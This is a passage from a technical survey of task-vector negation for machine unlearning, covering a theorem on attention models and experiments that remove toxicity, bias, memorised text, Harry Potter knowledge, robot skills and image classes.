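The third condition covers aligned tasks and involves no subtraction. It works only because the theorem counts even a moderate loss as failure. At α = 0.5 and λ = 0, the model has been trained only on task 1, and its output on task 2 is about half the required size. This gives a loss of about 0.5, which the theorem counts as failure, but the answer is still correct because the output has the right sign. In the digit experiment, the model for the aligned pair at λ = 0 was still 90.51% accurate on the task it had supposedly unlearned.

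### Why the proof works

The proof tracks how fine-tuning changes two matrices. The first, W, determines the attention weights and grows mainly in proportion to μμᵀ, so tokens carrying the pattern soon give nearly all their attention to one another. The second, V, processes the resulting mixtures. A fixed share of its rows grow long in the direction of μ or −μ, and the rest stay short. A model with both changes solves the task. The edit succeeds if the combined weights keep both changes for task 1 and lack at least one for task 2.

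The score for how strongly two pattern tokens attend to each other uses the pattern twice, once for each token, while V uses it once. An overlap of α between tasks therefore contributes α² to the attention score and α to the output. Compared with a copy trained on one task alone, and leaving out small terms, the edited model has these values:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 1 + λα² | λ + α² |
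| Output, if attention still works | 1 + λα | λ + α |

For irrelevant tasks, both values for task 1 are 1 whatever λ is. Both values for task 2 equal λ, so the model can't solve task 2 when λ is zero or negative.

For contradictory tasks, subtraction helps task 1. With α = −0.5 and λ = −1, the output on task 1 rises to 1.5, because −τ_2 points partly the same way as τ_1. But its attention score falls to 0.75 and would reach zero at λ = −4, which is why λ has a lower limit of −1/α². The limit gets tighter as the tasks become more opposed, and for a correlation of −0.849 it would be about −1.4, just outside the range that Li and colleagues tested on the digits.

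When two tasks are aligned, subtraction weakens both. With α = 0.5 and λ = −1, the formula gives an output of 0.5 on task 1, down from 1, and a negative output on task 2. In practice, the task 2 output ends up near zero, because the attention score for task 2 is also negative and the model no longer picks out that pattern. Under the theorem, the drop on task 1 counts as damage because the hinge loss is now 0.5, but the model's answers on task 1 may still be right. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so it doesn't rule out a useful subtraction for partly aligned tasks when accuracy is the measure.

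Unlike the account based on linearised models, this argument keeps the non-linear attention layer. It also derives the form of the task vectors from training and doesn't require them to be at right angles. But it covers only one layer and a very simple kind of data.

#### Subtraction that improves a third task

The same two quantities show how subtraction can help a model with a task that neither vector came from. Suppose the patterns of the two known tasks are at right angles, the new task's pattern has correlations γ_1 and γ_2 with them, and the edited model is θ_pre + λ_1τ_1 + λ_2τ_2. The theorem for this case requires two sums to each exceed 1 by a margin: λ_1γ_1 + λ_2γ_2 for the output, and λ_1γ_1² + λ_2γ_2² for the attention.

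Li and colleagues tested the theorem on a digit task with estimated correlations of 0.792 and −0.637. The best coefficients were 1.2 and −0.6, which gave 91.74% accuracy. The first vector alone gave 88.10%, the second alone 45.06%, and direct fine-tuning 92.21%. Subtracting the negatively correlated vector raises the output sum to 1.33 but lowers the attention sum to 0.51, which fails the theorem's condition. For this experiment, they lowered the threshold from just above 1 to 0.22, arguing that a real classifier may need a smaller margin. Because they chose the threshold to suit the network, the agreement between theory and experiment is weaker support for the theorem than it first appears.

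### Which range of λ is right

For contradictory tasks, the paper gives the upper end of the range for λ in three different ways. The summary of results has a value of order 1/α. The theorem has a small positive number times α. A remark after the theorem has minus a small positive number divided by α, which would be positive because α is negative, although the same remark calls for a negative λ. The proof in the appendix ends with the theorem's version:

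−Θ(1/α²) < λ < poly(ηδ)·α

Here Θ omits a constant factor, and poly(ηδ) is a small positive number that depends on the step size η and the share δ of tokens that carry the right pattern. The lower end is the same in all the versions.

In slides from April 2025, Li and colleagues simplify the range to −Θ(1/α²) ≤ λ ≤ 0 for both contradictory and irrelevant tasks. Including λ = 0 is correct because the model at that value is the copy fine-tuned on task 1, which has a low loss on that task and gives output with the wrong sign on a contradictory one.

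### Removing knowledge that is already present

The theorem's main limit is that its proof starts from small random weights, so the starting model knows neither task. λ = 0 counts as successful unlearning because the model fails task 2, but it fails because it never learned the task. The digit experiment has the same limit. For the irrelevant and contradictory pairs, Li and colleagues found good unlearning at λ ≤ 0, which includes no subtraction at all. For these pairs, the theorem establishes only that subtracting τ_2 does little harm to task 1.

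The formulas can be adapted to a model that knows both tasks, provided its weights are θ_pre + τ_1 + τ_2. Subtracting κτ_2 gives λ = 1 − κ. For irrelevant tasks, the condition λ ≤ 0 becomes κ ≥ 1, so the engineer has to subtract at least the whole vector. Subtracting half would leave the output on task 2 at 0.5, which still has the right sign. Subtracting exactly the whole vector only undoes the addition of τ_2, but the theorem also shows that going somewhat past κ = 1 is safe for task 1.

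For aligned tasks with α = 0.5, subtracting the whole vector leaves an output of 1 on task 1 and 0.5 on task 2. The model can still answer task 2 because it learned part of the same pattern from task 1. A model trained on task 1 alone would have the same ability, so the removal is perfect if the goal is to match that model, though it fails if the goal is to eliminate the skill.

The theorem doesn't cover a model trained on both tasks at once, because joint training isn't additive. It also doesn't cover a skill learned during pre-training, such as CLIP's ability to recognise traffic signs, because no separately trained τ_2 was added to the weights.

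### Forgetting the first Harry Potter novel

Li and colleagues' language-model experiment does remove something the model has learned. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter novel alone, subtracted the original Phi-1.5 weights to get a task vector, and subtracted that vector from the model trained on all three books.

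The first Harry Potter novel had an estimated correlation of 0.498 with the second and 0.239 with *Pride and Prejudice*. The researchers scored the models with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a generated text shares with the original, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. They repeated the test with low-rank adapters and with Phi-3-small, which has seven billion parameters. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = −1, the strongest subtraction they tried.

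| Model and vector | First Harry Potter novel (to forget) | Second Harry Potter novel | *Pride and Prejudice* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, full vector | 0.221 to 0.139 (−37.2%) | 0.230 to 0.150 (−34.7%) | 0.198 to 0.168 (−15.1%) |
| Phi-1.5, low-rank vector | 0.243 to 0.157 (−35.5%) | 0.234 to 0.177 (−24.1%) | 0.211 to 0.182 (−13.8%) |
| Phi-3-small, low-rank vector | 0.257 to 0.114 (−55.6%) | 0.269 to 0.156 (−41.9%) | 0.194 to 0.154 (−20.6%) |

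The starting scores in the first row are calculated from the final scores and the percentage decreases. Li and colleagues report a 52.29% decrease for the second Harry Potter novel on Phi-3-small, but the decrease calculated from their scores is 41.9%.

The more closely related book lost more in every test, as the theory predicts. In the simplified model, subtracting a vector lowers the output on another task by α times as much as on the target, where α is the correlation between the two tasks. With Phi-1.5, the second Harry Potter novel lost between 0.7 and 0.9 times as much as the first, in percentage terms, and *Pride and Prejudice* lost about 0.4 times as much. Both ratios are well above the estimated correlations of 0.5 and 0.24, so the formula predicts the correct order but underestimates the losses.

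Some of the damage may not come from the relation between the books. Two passages of English share many common words, so a model can score around 0.2 without reciting a book. Its score would also fall if the edit made it write worse in general, and Li and colleagues report no measure of general ability that could separate this from forgetting. With only two comparison books, differences in period and style could matter as much as the correlation.

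Li and colleagues treat the loss on the second Harry Potter novel as confirmation of the theory. A publisher who wants the whole series removed would welcome that loss. If the request covers only the first novel, the loss is collateral damage, because a model retrained without that novel would still have the second in its training data.

### Editing with part of the vector

Much of a task vector is also redundant because of how fine-tuning changes the two matrices. Li and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, can approximate the change to each of W and V. For a thousand-by-thousand matrix, that replaces a million numbers with two thousand. The theorems still hold under this approximation, with a somewhat larger error. Rank one is enough here because each artificial task has only one pattern. The researchers expect tasks with more patterns to need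 a higher rank.

For the low-rank rows in the table, the researchers trained rank-32 adapters from the start instead of compressing a finished vector. The adapters had 0.35% as many trainable parameters as the full model and cut peak memory use by 54%. On Phi-1.5, they produced almost as much forgetting as the full vector and did less damage to the model's performance on the second Harry Potter novel, though a single comparison can't show whether that is a general advantage.

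Li and colleagues also prove that all the theorems still hold if an engineer deletes from the task vector the rows of V that stay short. Ignoring constants, these rows are √(log B / B) times as long as the long rows, where B is the number of examples in each training step. At B = 1,000 this factor is about 0.08. The long rows remain a fixed share of the rows however wide the network is, so the result doesn't guarantee that a small fraction of the vector will be enough.

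Neither shortcut should make negation more selective when tasks overlap. In the theory, the long rows all point along μ_2 or −μ_2, so each row's effect on task 1 is α times its effect on task 2. Deleting some of them would reduce the forgetting of task 2 and the damage to task 1 together, much like choosing a smaller λ. To spare task 1, an engineer would have to change the direction of the rows, replacing μ_2 with μ_2 − αμ_1, which is perpendicular to μ_1. This keeps 1 − α² of the effect on task 2, which is 75% at α = 0.5 but only about 21% at α = 0.891. The closer two tasks are, the less an engineer can remove from one without affecting the other. Weighting each parameter of the vector separately, as Cai and colleagues do, can help only to the extent that the two tasks depend on different weights.

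## Toxic and harmful text: separating the unwanted part from general skill

To write an insult, a language model needs grammar, vocabulary and some grasp of what it is replying to. Fine-tuning a copy on toxic text can strengthen these skills along with the toxicity, so subtracting the whole task vector may weaken both. According to the theory behind the coloured-digit experiments, an engineer can avoid harming a related task only by changing the vector's direction. Several methods try to do this for language models, and they differ mainly in which part of the vector they treat as general skill.

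Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this damage in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*. They trained one adapter for Meta's LLaMA-7B language model on ordinary instructions and answers, and another on the same instructions with false answers written by ChatGPT. When they subtracted the second adapter from the first, the model's writing became repetitive once λ passed about 0.6. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, it chose the tortoise and kept repeating that it can move slowly and steadily. At λ = 1 the answer was gibberish. False answers still have to be coherent and address the question, so the second adapter had also learned to write coherent, relevant answers.

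### Negating an adapter

A low-rank adapter represents the change to a weight matrix as a product, ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. To reverse the change, an engineer flips the sign of one factor:

(−B)A = −BA, but (−B)(−A) = BA

Flipping both factors therefore has no effect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, using an adapter trained on toxic comments. With both signs flipped, the model produced toxic text 34.3% of the time, the same rate as with the original adapter.

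They also negated (IA)³, a smaller kind of adapter that multiplies some of the model's internal values by a learned vector l. An entry of 1 changes nothing, so they negated l by replacing it with 2 − l, which turns an entry of 1.1 into 0.9. Flipping the sign of l instead raised perplexity from 16 to at least 844.

The test followed the 2022 GPT-2 Large experiment, with the same comments and perplexity limit. The unedited model produced toxic text 5.8% of the time and had a perplexity of 16.44.

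| What was trained | Toxic texts after training | λ | Toxic texts after negation | Perplexity after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 50.2% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| Low-rank adapter | 34.3% | 1 | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| (IA)³ adapter | 20.5% | 0.6 | 0.9% | 16.92 |

The adapters learned less toxicity than full fine-tuning, but subtracting them removed more. In the 2022 image experiments, by contrast, negation tended to remove more when fine-tuning had added more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapters disturb unrelated abilities less because they change far fewer parameters. That may be right, but the adapters also trained for twice as many passes at a learning rate 50 times higher. Subtracting full fine-tuning brought toxicity down to 0.8% in 2022, so gaps of about a percentage point can also come from the details of a run.

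They then detoxified Alpaca-LoRA, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions thanks to an adapter. They trained that adapter further on 26,792 toxic pairs of instructions and answers, and subtracted only what the further training had changed:

θ_new = θ_A − λ(θ_toxic − θ_A) = (1 + λ)θ_A − λθ_toxic

Here θ_A is the original Alpaca adapter. At λ = 0.4, the share of toxic replies to 100 toxic instructions fell from 20% to 6%, and replies to 100 ordinary instructions remained non-toxic. GPT-4's helpfulness rating for the ordinary replies fell from 7.87 to 7.63 out of 10. Members of the research team preferred the original model's ordinary replies in 31% of cases and the edited model's in 27%.

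The choice of reference checkpoint probably matters. Alpaca-LoRA could already follow instructions, so it had little of that skill left to learn from the toxic training. Hu and colleagues trained their unwanted adapter separately, and it had to learn both instruction following and falsehood. Their baseline subtracts λθ_toxic without the extra λθ_A in the formula above, so it is a harsher edit than the one that worked on Alpaca-LoRA.

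### Comparing toxic text with ordinary text

To fix the problems with direct subtraction, Hu and colleagues compare the two adapters one matrix row at a time. Let v₊ be a row of the ordinary adapter's weight change and v₋ the matching row of the unwanted adapter's. They treat the direction halfway between v₊ and v₋ as general ability, remove the component of v₋ along that direction, and subtract λ times what remains.

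The algebra turns out to be simple. If u₊ and u₋ are the two rows scaled to length 1, the component of u₋ along their sum is exactly half the sum. What remains of v₋ is therefore

e = |v₋|(u₋ − u₊)/2

and the edited row is

v₊ − λe = (1 + λ|v₋| / 2|v₊|)v₊ − (λ/2)v₋

The method subtracts λ/2 times the unwanted row, rather than λ times, and adds back some of the ordinary row. When the two rows have equal length, this is the Alpaca-LoRA formula with λ/2 in place of λ. The method always treats the rows' average direction as the shared part, without measuring how much skill they really share.

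On 200 test instructions, half of them toxic, the ordinary adapter gave toxic replies 12.5% of the time. Direct subtraction lowered this to 10% at its best λ, and the row-by-row method lowered it to 6%. With an ordinary adapter trained on a different instruction set, direct subtraction raised the rate slightly, from 14.5% to 16%, while the row-by-row method lowered it to 10.5%. Hu and colleagues found little damage to reasoning and factual knowledge, but they tested this on models edited for truthfulness at λ = 1, whereas their best toxicity result came at λ = 2.

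#### Ethos

*Ethos* (Gao, Niu and colleagues, 2024) also compares unwanted text with acceptable text, then filters the task vector by size. The procedure for toxicity is as follows.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on non-toxic comments. Its weight change is the auxiliary vector, τ_aux.
2. Decompose each weight matrix of this copy by singular value decomposition, W = Σ s_k u_k v_kᵀ. Each term takes one input direction, v_k, to one output direction, u_k, with strength s_k.
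3. Fine-tune another copy of the pre-trained model on toxic comments and express its weight change ΔW in those directions, as S = UᵀΔWV.
4. Set every entry of S to zero if it is smaller than 3% of the largest entry. The entries that survive should represent toxicity.
5. Convert the filtered S back into a weight change, USVᵀ. These changes make up the filtered vector τ_f, and the edited model is θ_pre + τ_aux − λτ_f.

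The filter assumes that a pre-trained model already has plenty of general knowledge, so fine-tuning should change that knowledge little and the unwanted behavior a lot. This isn't guaranteed, because a model could need a large change to learn the style of online comments and only a small one to become ruder.

The table shows the results for OPT-1.3B, another language model from Meta, at λ = 0.6.

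| Edit | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Plain negation | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Auxiliary vector, no filter | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| Filter, no auxiliary vector | 1.5% | 16.6 |
| Full Ethos | 0.0% | 12.6 |

Nearly all the protection comes from the auxiliary vector, which requires an extra round of fine-tuning on about 23,000 harmless comments. The filter alone did no better than plain negation. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the auxiliary training, which they say aligns the directions in which they measure the toxic vector. But the unfiltered version worked almost as well without using those directions.

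A simpler explanation is that the shared skill partly cancels. Suppose the non-toxic vector is g + a and the toxic one is g + t, where g is what both copies learned about writing comments. Plain negation changes the weights by −λg − λt. Adding the non-toxic vector as well makes the change (1 − λ)g + a − λt. At λ = 0.6, the coefficient of g goes from −0.6 to +0.4, so the model gains some of the shared skill instead of losing it.

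On an Alpaca model built from Llama-2-7B, the unfiltered edit lowered toxic replies from 10.5% to 6%, and the filtered edit lowered them to 5%. The test used 200 instructions, so the two edits differed by only two replies. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming stayed close to the original model's.

The unfiltered edit is the same kind of direct subtraction that produced garbled text in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but here perplexity hardly changed even at λ = 1. Differences in the base models and the unwanted material may explain this. Perplexity also may not have reflected the problem, because a model can predict a given text well and still repeat itself when it writes its own.

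#### Bias and memorised text

For bias, Gao and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, with one more stereotyped than the other. They built the unwanted vector from the more stereotyped sentences and the auxiliary vector from the less stereotyped ones. They then measured how often GPT-2 preferred a stereotyped association, where 50% means no preference.

| Attribute | Unedited | Plain negation | Ethos |
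|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 68.7% | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| Race | 62.7% | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| Religion | 65.1% | 61.9% | 61.0% |

These gains are modest, and on race Ethos did worse than plain negation. It preserved language ability a little better, though. On the gender test, the score for preferring meaningful sentences to meaningless ones fell by 1.9 points, compared with 3.6 for plain negation. With the smallest GPT-2, Ethos left gender bias unchanged but beat two other debiasing methods on race and religion.

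In the last experiment, the researchers tried to make GPT-Neo models forget passages from their training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted how often it reproduced the next 50 exactly. The larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so for 44.7% of the passages. Plain negation at λ = 1 lowered this to 3.8% and raised perplexity only from 11.3 to 11.8. A GPT-2 model of similar size that had never been trained on GPT-Neo's training data reproduced 1.9%.

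This result is better than the 2022 experiments would suggest, since negation was weakest there when a model already showed a behaviour strongly. But GPT-Neo recited fewer than half of the passages before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could still strengthen the behaviour. Ethos did no better, with 4.4% of passages recited and almost the same perplexity. It had no auxiliary vector here, and the size filter again helped little on its own.

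### Changing what the copy learns

The unwanted copy can also be trained differently. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from giving harmful answers, such as instructions for a crime. They found that models still gave too many harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers followed by negation. Their method, Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), trains the copy with three loss terms and then subtracts the whole vector at λ = 1.

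- Guided distortion is ordinary training on harmful questions and their harmful answers.
- Random disassociation also trains the copy to answer each harmful question with harmful answers taken from other questions.
- Preservation divergence compares the copy's outputs with the original model's on harmless questions.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 judged which replies were harmful. The similarity column gives scores from BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning. It compares each model's replies to harmless prompts with the original model's replies.

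| Edit | Harmful replies, training prompts | Harmful replies, new prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 55% | 19.8 | 0.85 |
| Plain negation | 35% | 39% | 72.2 | −1.34 |
| Training on harmless data | 52% | 51% | 15.8 | −0.85 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | above 1,000 | −2.12 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 | −1.21 |
| SKU without random answers | 28.5% | 32% | 22.9 | −1.15 |
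| SKU without the harmless-prompt term | 5.5% | 6% | 30.5 | −1.29 |

SKU also reduced the rate for training prompts to 3% in OPT-2.7B and Llama-2-13B, where plain negation left 29.5% and 37%. Most of this improvement came from the random answers. A copy trained on only one harmful answer to each question can learn that particular answer, so the model may still give a different harmful one after subtraction. Training on several answers should make the vector represent harmful answering more generally. The extra loss terms may also have made the vector longer, which would act like a larger λ, and the comparison at λ = 1 can't separate the two effects.

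Liu and colleagues use the harmless-prompt term to move the copy away from the original model on harmless prompts, so that subtraction will reverse the movement and preserve useful behaviour. This reasoning is puzzling because the edit starts from the original model, whose behaviour on those prompts hasn't changed. To first order, subtraction preserves the original model's outputs on harmless prompts only if training didn't change the copy's outputs on them.

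Their printed equations describe this safer rule. They define the divergence with a minus sign and add its gradient in the training update, which pulls the copy's outputs towards the original's. Removing the term raised perplexity from 24.9 to 30.5, which fits the equations better than it fits the explanation.

SKU avoids the collapse that gradient ascent caused, but the evidence that it preserves general skill is thin. The edited model's harmless replies were very different from the original's. Their similarity score fell from 0.85 to −1.21, only slightly better than with plain negation. The low perplexity shows only that the replies were fluent. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether the edit withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

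### Removing what many task vectors share

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (December 2025) compares the toxic vector with a pool of other vectors. It treats whatever the toxic vector shares with them as general skill and subtracts only the rest, which it calls the unique component.

Each task vector contributes a matrix to every layer, and that matrix can change the layer's output only in directions within its column space. Singular value decomposition gives a matrix U whose columns span this space, and P = UUᵀ projects any direction onto it. For two task vectors, the method computes P_1P_2. This product leaves a direction unchanged, with an eigenvalue of 1, if it lies in both column spaces, and shrinks it if it lies in only one.

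In practice, the method counts a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85, which for two vectors means an angle of less than about 23 degrees. It projects the toxic weight change onto the shared directions and subtracts the result to get the unique component. This definition only makes sense if each vector leaves some output directions unchanged. If one vector's weight change spans every direction, its P is the identity matrix, and no part of the other vector can count as unique. The toxic copies of Llama-2-7B used adapters of rank 256, which limits the number of directions they can change.

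The researchers made one toxic vector from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic and harmless statements, and another from RealToxicityPrompts. The comparison pool came from public versions of Llama-2-7B trained on material such as physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire. The control column averages the scores on four tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and question answering in several languages.

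| Edit | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain negation | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
| Unique component | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The paper's abstract reports a 47% reduction in toxicity. This is a drop of 47 percentage points on ToxiGen, from 79.1 for the unedited model to 32.1, or 59% in relative terms. The gain over plain negation better measures what the decomposition adds. It was 41 points on ToxiGen and about 11 on RealToxicityPrompts.

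Subtracting the unique component also did less damage to the control tasks, which lost between one and two points on average instead of more than four. There is one control average for each of the two toxic vectors. Each vector was tested on the benchmark that supplied its training data, so the table doesn't show whether the ToxiGen vector would reduce other kinds of toxicity. Model Surgery, which uses the model's internal activations to choose which rows of the weight matrices to adjust, did about as well overall. The decomposition doesn't need activations, but it requires a pool of suitable models with the same starting weights.

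Further tests support the idea behind the method. Control-task scores fell more slowly as the pool grew and fastest when it contained only two chat models. Raising the eigenvalue threshold too far left shared directions in the unique component and sharply lowered control-task scores. Lowering it to 0.8 preserved those scores but removed less toxicity.

The pool can also cause the method to keep what it should remove. It includes Meta's chat version of Llama 2, whose training discouraged toxic replies, and two "uncensored" models. A column space doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so safety training and toxic training could change the weights along the same direction with opposite signs. The method would then count that direction as shared and keep it.

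### How separable toxicity is

These experiments suggest that comparing the toxic vector with vectors for wanted text works better than judging its parts by size. But the comparison protects only the skills used in that text. For example, a comparison with harmless online comments may preserve the model's ability to write in that style but not its ability to do mathematics.

Newer work also suggests that toxicity may not occupy a distinct part of the weights. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) removes toxic directions from language models by projection. Removing more directions further reduced both toxicity and general ability, with no clear boundary between the two. Projections in early layers harmed general ability the most, and those in late layers removed less toxicity. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that toxicity is spread across layers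 and that a method similar to RMU worked poorly on it.

That paper also cites evidence that preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, leaves the toxic directions in place and teaches the model to avoid them. A low toxicity score after negation doesn't rule out something similar, so the model may still be able to produce toxic text under prompts that the test did not include.

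A study of robots shows how hard it can be to separate skills by geometry alone. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted task vectors from models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. When they tried to remove two skills together, they also made the vectors perpendicular to those of the skills they wanted to keep. At λ = 1 the robot could no longer do anything, while at λ = 0.5 it kept the control skill but still succeeded at the unwanted tasks 15 to 40% of the time.

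Removing one skill at a time worked better, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues could suppress five skills without an immediate general collapse. For these, success on the target skill fell to zero when the robot was tested from new starting positions. The other skills kept 52% of their original success rate on average, with a range of 4% to 78% depending on which skill was removed. The average cosine between task vectors did not explain the differences. These figures may overstate the risk for a chatbot, because a robot's small errors can build up over a long sequence of movements, but long chains of reasoning can fail in the same way.

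## Image classes: combining many fine-tuning runs or solving for the vector

A task vector comes from one fine-tuning run, and another run on the same data gives a different vector. *NegMerge* measured how much this matters, using the smallest CLIP model and the eight image tasks from 2022. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned many copies under different settings and subtracted each copy's vector separately. Accuracy on the task to be forgotten varied by up to 15 percentage points across settings. The settings that removed the most also tended to reduce ImageNet accuracy the most, so no single run was best on both measures.

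So a poor result from one fine-tuning recipe is weak evidence that negation can't work. When Shi and Wang used ordinary negation to try to remove a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, the result was 6.1 points away from the retrained model on average. NegMerge reports the same kind of test, in which a search over 27 fine-tuning settings brought the gap down to 1.6 points, also with ordinary negation. The two tests used different networks, so the search may not explain the whole difference.

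Searching takes a lot of compute because the usual procedure tries about 20 values of λ for every candidate vector. With 30 fine-tuned copies, that requires about 600 evaluations, and the engineer then keeps one copy and discards the rest.

### Keeping the entries on which all runs agree

NegMerge uses every copy from the search.

1. Fine-tune 10 to 30 copies of the model on the forget set, each with different settings.
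2. Compute the task vector of each copy.
3. For each weight, check whether its entry has the same sign in all the vectors. If not, set the entry to zero.
4. Average the remaining entries across the vectors and subtract λ times the result from the original model.

Suppose there are three copies and three weights, and the task vectors are

τ_1 = (0.04, −0.02, 0.01)

τ_2 = (0.02, −0.03, −0.02)

τ_3 = (0.03, −0.01, 0.04)

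All three runs raised the first weight and lowered the second, so the entries for those weights are the average changes, 0.03 and −0.02. The runs did not all move the third weight in the same direction, so its entry is 0. The merged vector is (0.03, −0.02, 0). If the original weights are (0.50, 0.10, 0.30), subtracting the merged vector at λ = 1 gives (0.47, 0.12, 0.30). A plain average would also have moved the third weight, to 0.29.

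The engineer then tests only one vector, which takes 20 evaluations instead of 600. NegMerge still requires the 30 fine-tuning runs, so it saves compute only for someone who would have run the search anyway.

For the CLIP experiments, the researchers made 30 copies per task by varying how strongly they distorted the training images. They chose λ by the 95% rule, so ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same for every method. The table shows average percentage accuracy on the eight target tasks. The last two rows use linearised models, which the researchers tested only in the two smaller sizes.

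| Vector | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained) | 48.1 | 55.5 | 65.2 |
| Best single run | 23.6 | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| Plain average of 30 runs | 22.5 | 21.5 | 18.1 |
| NegMerge | 20.8 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Best single run, linearised | 8.9 | 6.9 | – |
| NegMerge, linearised | 8.0 | 6.6 | – |

NegMerge removed more than the best single run for every model, but only by one to three points. Linearising the model helped far more. The gain was uneven across tasks, and for ViT-L/14 it came entirely from two of them. NegMerge left 8.8% accuracy instead of 17.0% on aerial scenes (RESISC45), and 43.6% instead of 51.6% on SUN397, the task where negation had removed the least in 2022. On satellite images (EuroSAT), it did worse than the best single run, leaving 9.1% accuracy instead of 5.4%.

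The researchers repeated the ViT-B/32 test with six other pools of copies. Some pools varied the learning rate, the weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and the label smoothing (which trains the model towards slightly less certain answers). NegMerge beat the best single run in every pool, by 1.0 to 2.9 points.

For class removal, they trained a ResNet-18 convolutional network to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then tried to remove one class. "Judged unseen" is again the result of a membership inference attack on the forgotten images.

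| Model | Accuracy on removed class | Retain-set accuracy | Test accuracy | Judged unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| Best single run | 0.1% | 95.3% | 80.6% | 100.0% |
| NegMerge | 0.8% | 96.8% | 81.8% | 99.8% |

Both edits removed the class almost completely, which Shi and Wang's straight negation had failed to do on the same dataset. But both lowered test accuracy by more than ten points, and merging recovered only about one point.

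### Why agreement might mark the forget set

The sign rule relies on every copy training on the same forget set with different settings. A change caused by the images should therefore appear in every run, while a change caused by the settings should appear only in some. *NegMerge* calls this a conjecture and acknowledges that the method lacks a theoretical justification.

The agreement is far too common to be chance. Fine-tuning changed about 52% of the model's weights, because the researchers froze the rest. With 30 copies, the signs agreed for 5 to 10% of all the weights, or between a tenth and a fifth of those that could change. If the signs were random, all 30 would agree for about one weight in 500 million.

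To test the rule, the researchers also subtracted a vector made only of the entries it discards. The table gives target accuracy for ViT-B/32 on three tasks. ImageNet accuracy was between 60 and 61% after each of the three edits.

| Entries used | Cars | Textures (DTD) | Scenes (SUN397) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained) | 59.6% | 43.9% | 63.3% |
| All | 31.7% | 29.6% | 51.4% |
| Only those with conflicting signs | 40.2% | 31.9% | 58.3% |
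| Only those with agreeing signs | 27.4% | 27.2% | 47.2% |

The agreeing entries worked best, as the conjecture predicts. Yet the discarded entries still lowered accuracy on Cars by 19 points, so they also contain a good deal about the target. One reason may be that the rule requires unanimity. An entry on which 29 of 30 runs agree is discarded, so one badly chosen run can remove useful entries from the merged vector. The researchers recommend including only reasonable settings in the pool for a similar reason. Merging more runs doesn't always help. Accuracy on Cars after negation was 30.5% with five runs, 26.6% with ten and 27.4% with thirty.

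Agreement between copies also doesn't show whether an entry matters only for the forget set or for other data too. If every copy improves at detecting edges while it learns to recognise cars, the entries for edges will agree, and subtracting them will harm other tasks. The rule does seem to give some protection. It zeroed 73% of the entries in the earliest third of the layers, where networks tend to hold general features, and 63% in the last third. When the researchers added the merged Cars vector instead of subtracting it, ImageNet accuracy fell by 5 points, compared with 14 for the best single run, and the gain on Cars was about the same. But ImageNet was the only control task in these tests, and accuracy on it has proved fairly easy to preserve.

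Two merging methods designed for addition did worse than the best single run. TIES-Merging, which settles sign conflicts by a vote, left average accuracy at 26.2% on ViT-B/32, and MagMax, which takes the largest entry for each weight, left it at 25.2%. *CATA* addresses a different problem, using conflict-averse merging to combine the vectors of successive deletion requests.

### Averaging outputs instead of weights

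Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic*, also found that task vectors are sensitive to the fine-tuning configuration. They connect this to variance in the models' predictions, and unlearning is less effective when that variance is higher. They therefore average the predictions of many edited models.

They start with Q task vectors from different fine-tuning runs and consider every mixture

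τ(a) = a_1τ_1 + … + a_Qτ_Q, with each a_q ≥ 0 and a_1 + … + a_Q = 1

These mixtures form a simplex, which is a line segment for two vectors, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each point in it gives an edited model. Dong and colleagues derive a closed formula for the average over infinitely many models drawn evenly from the simplex. This avoids running many randomly drawn models and averaging their outputs, which would take too much computation.

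Averaging outputs differs from averaging weights whenever the output is not linear in the weights. Suppose a model has one weight w and output w², and two runs lead to edited weights of 1 and 3. The average weight is 2, which gives an output of 4. If w is drawn uniformly from between 1 and 3, the average output is about 4.33. In a linearised model, the ensemble would give the same output as a plain average of the task vectors.

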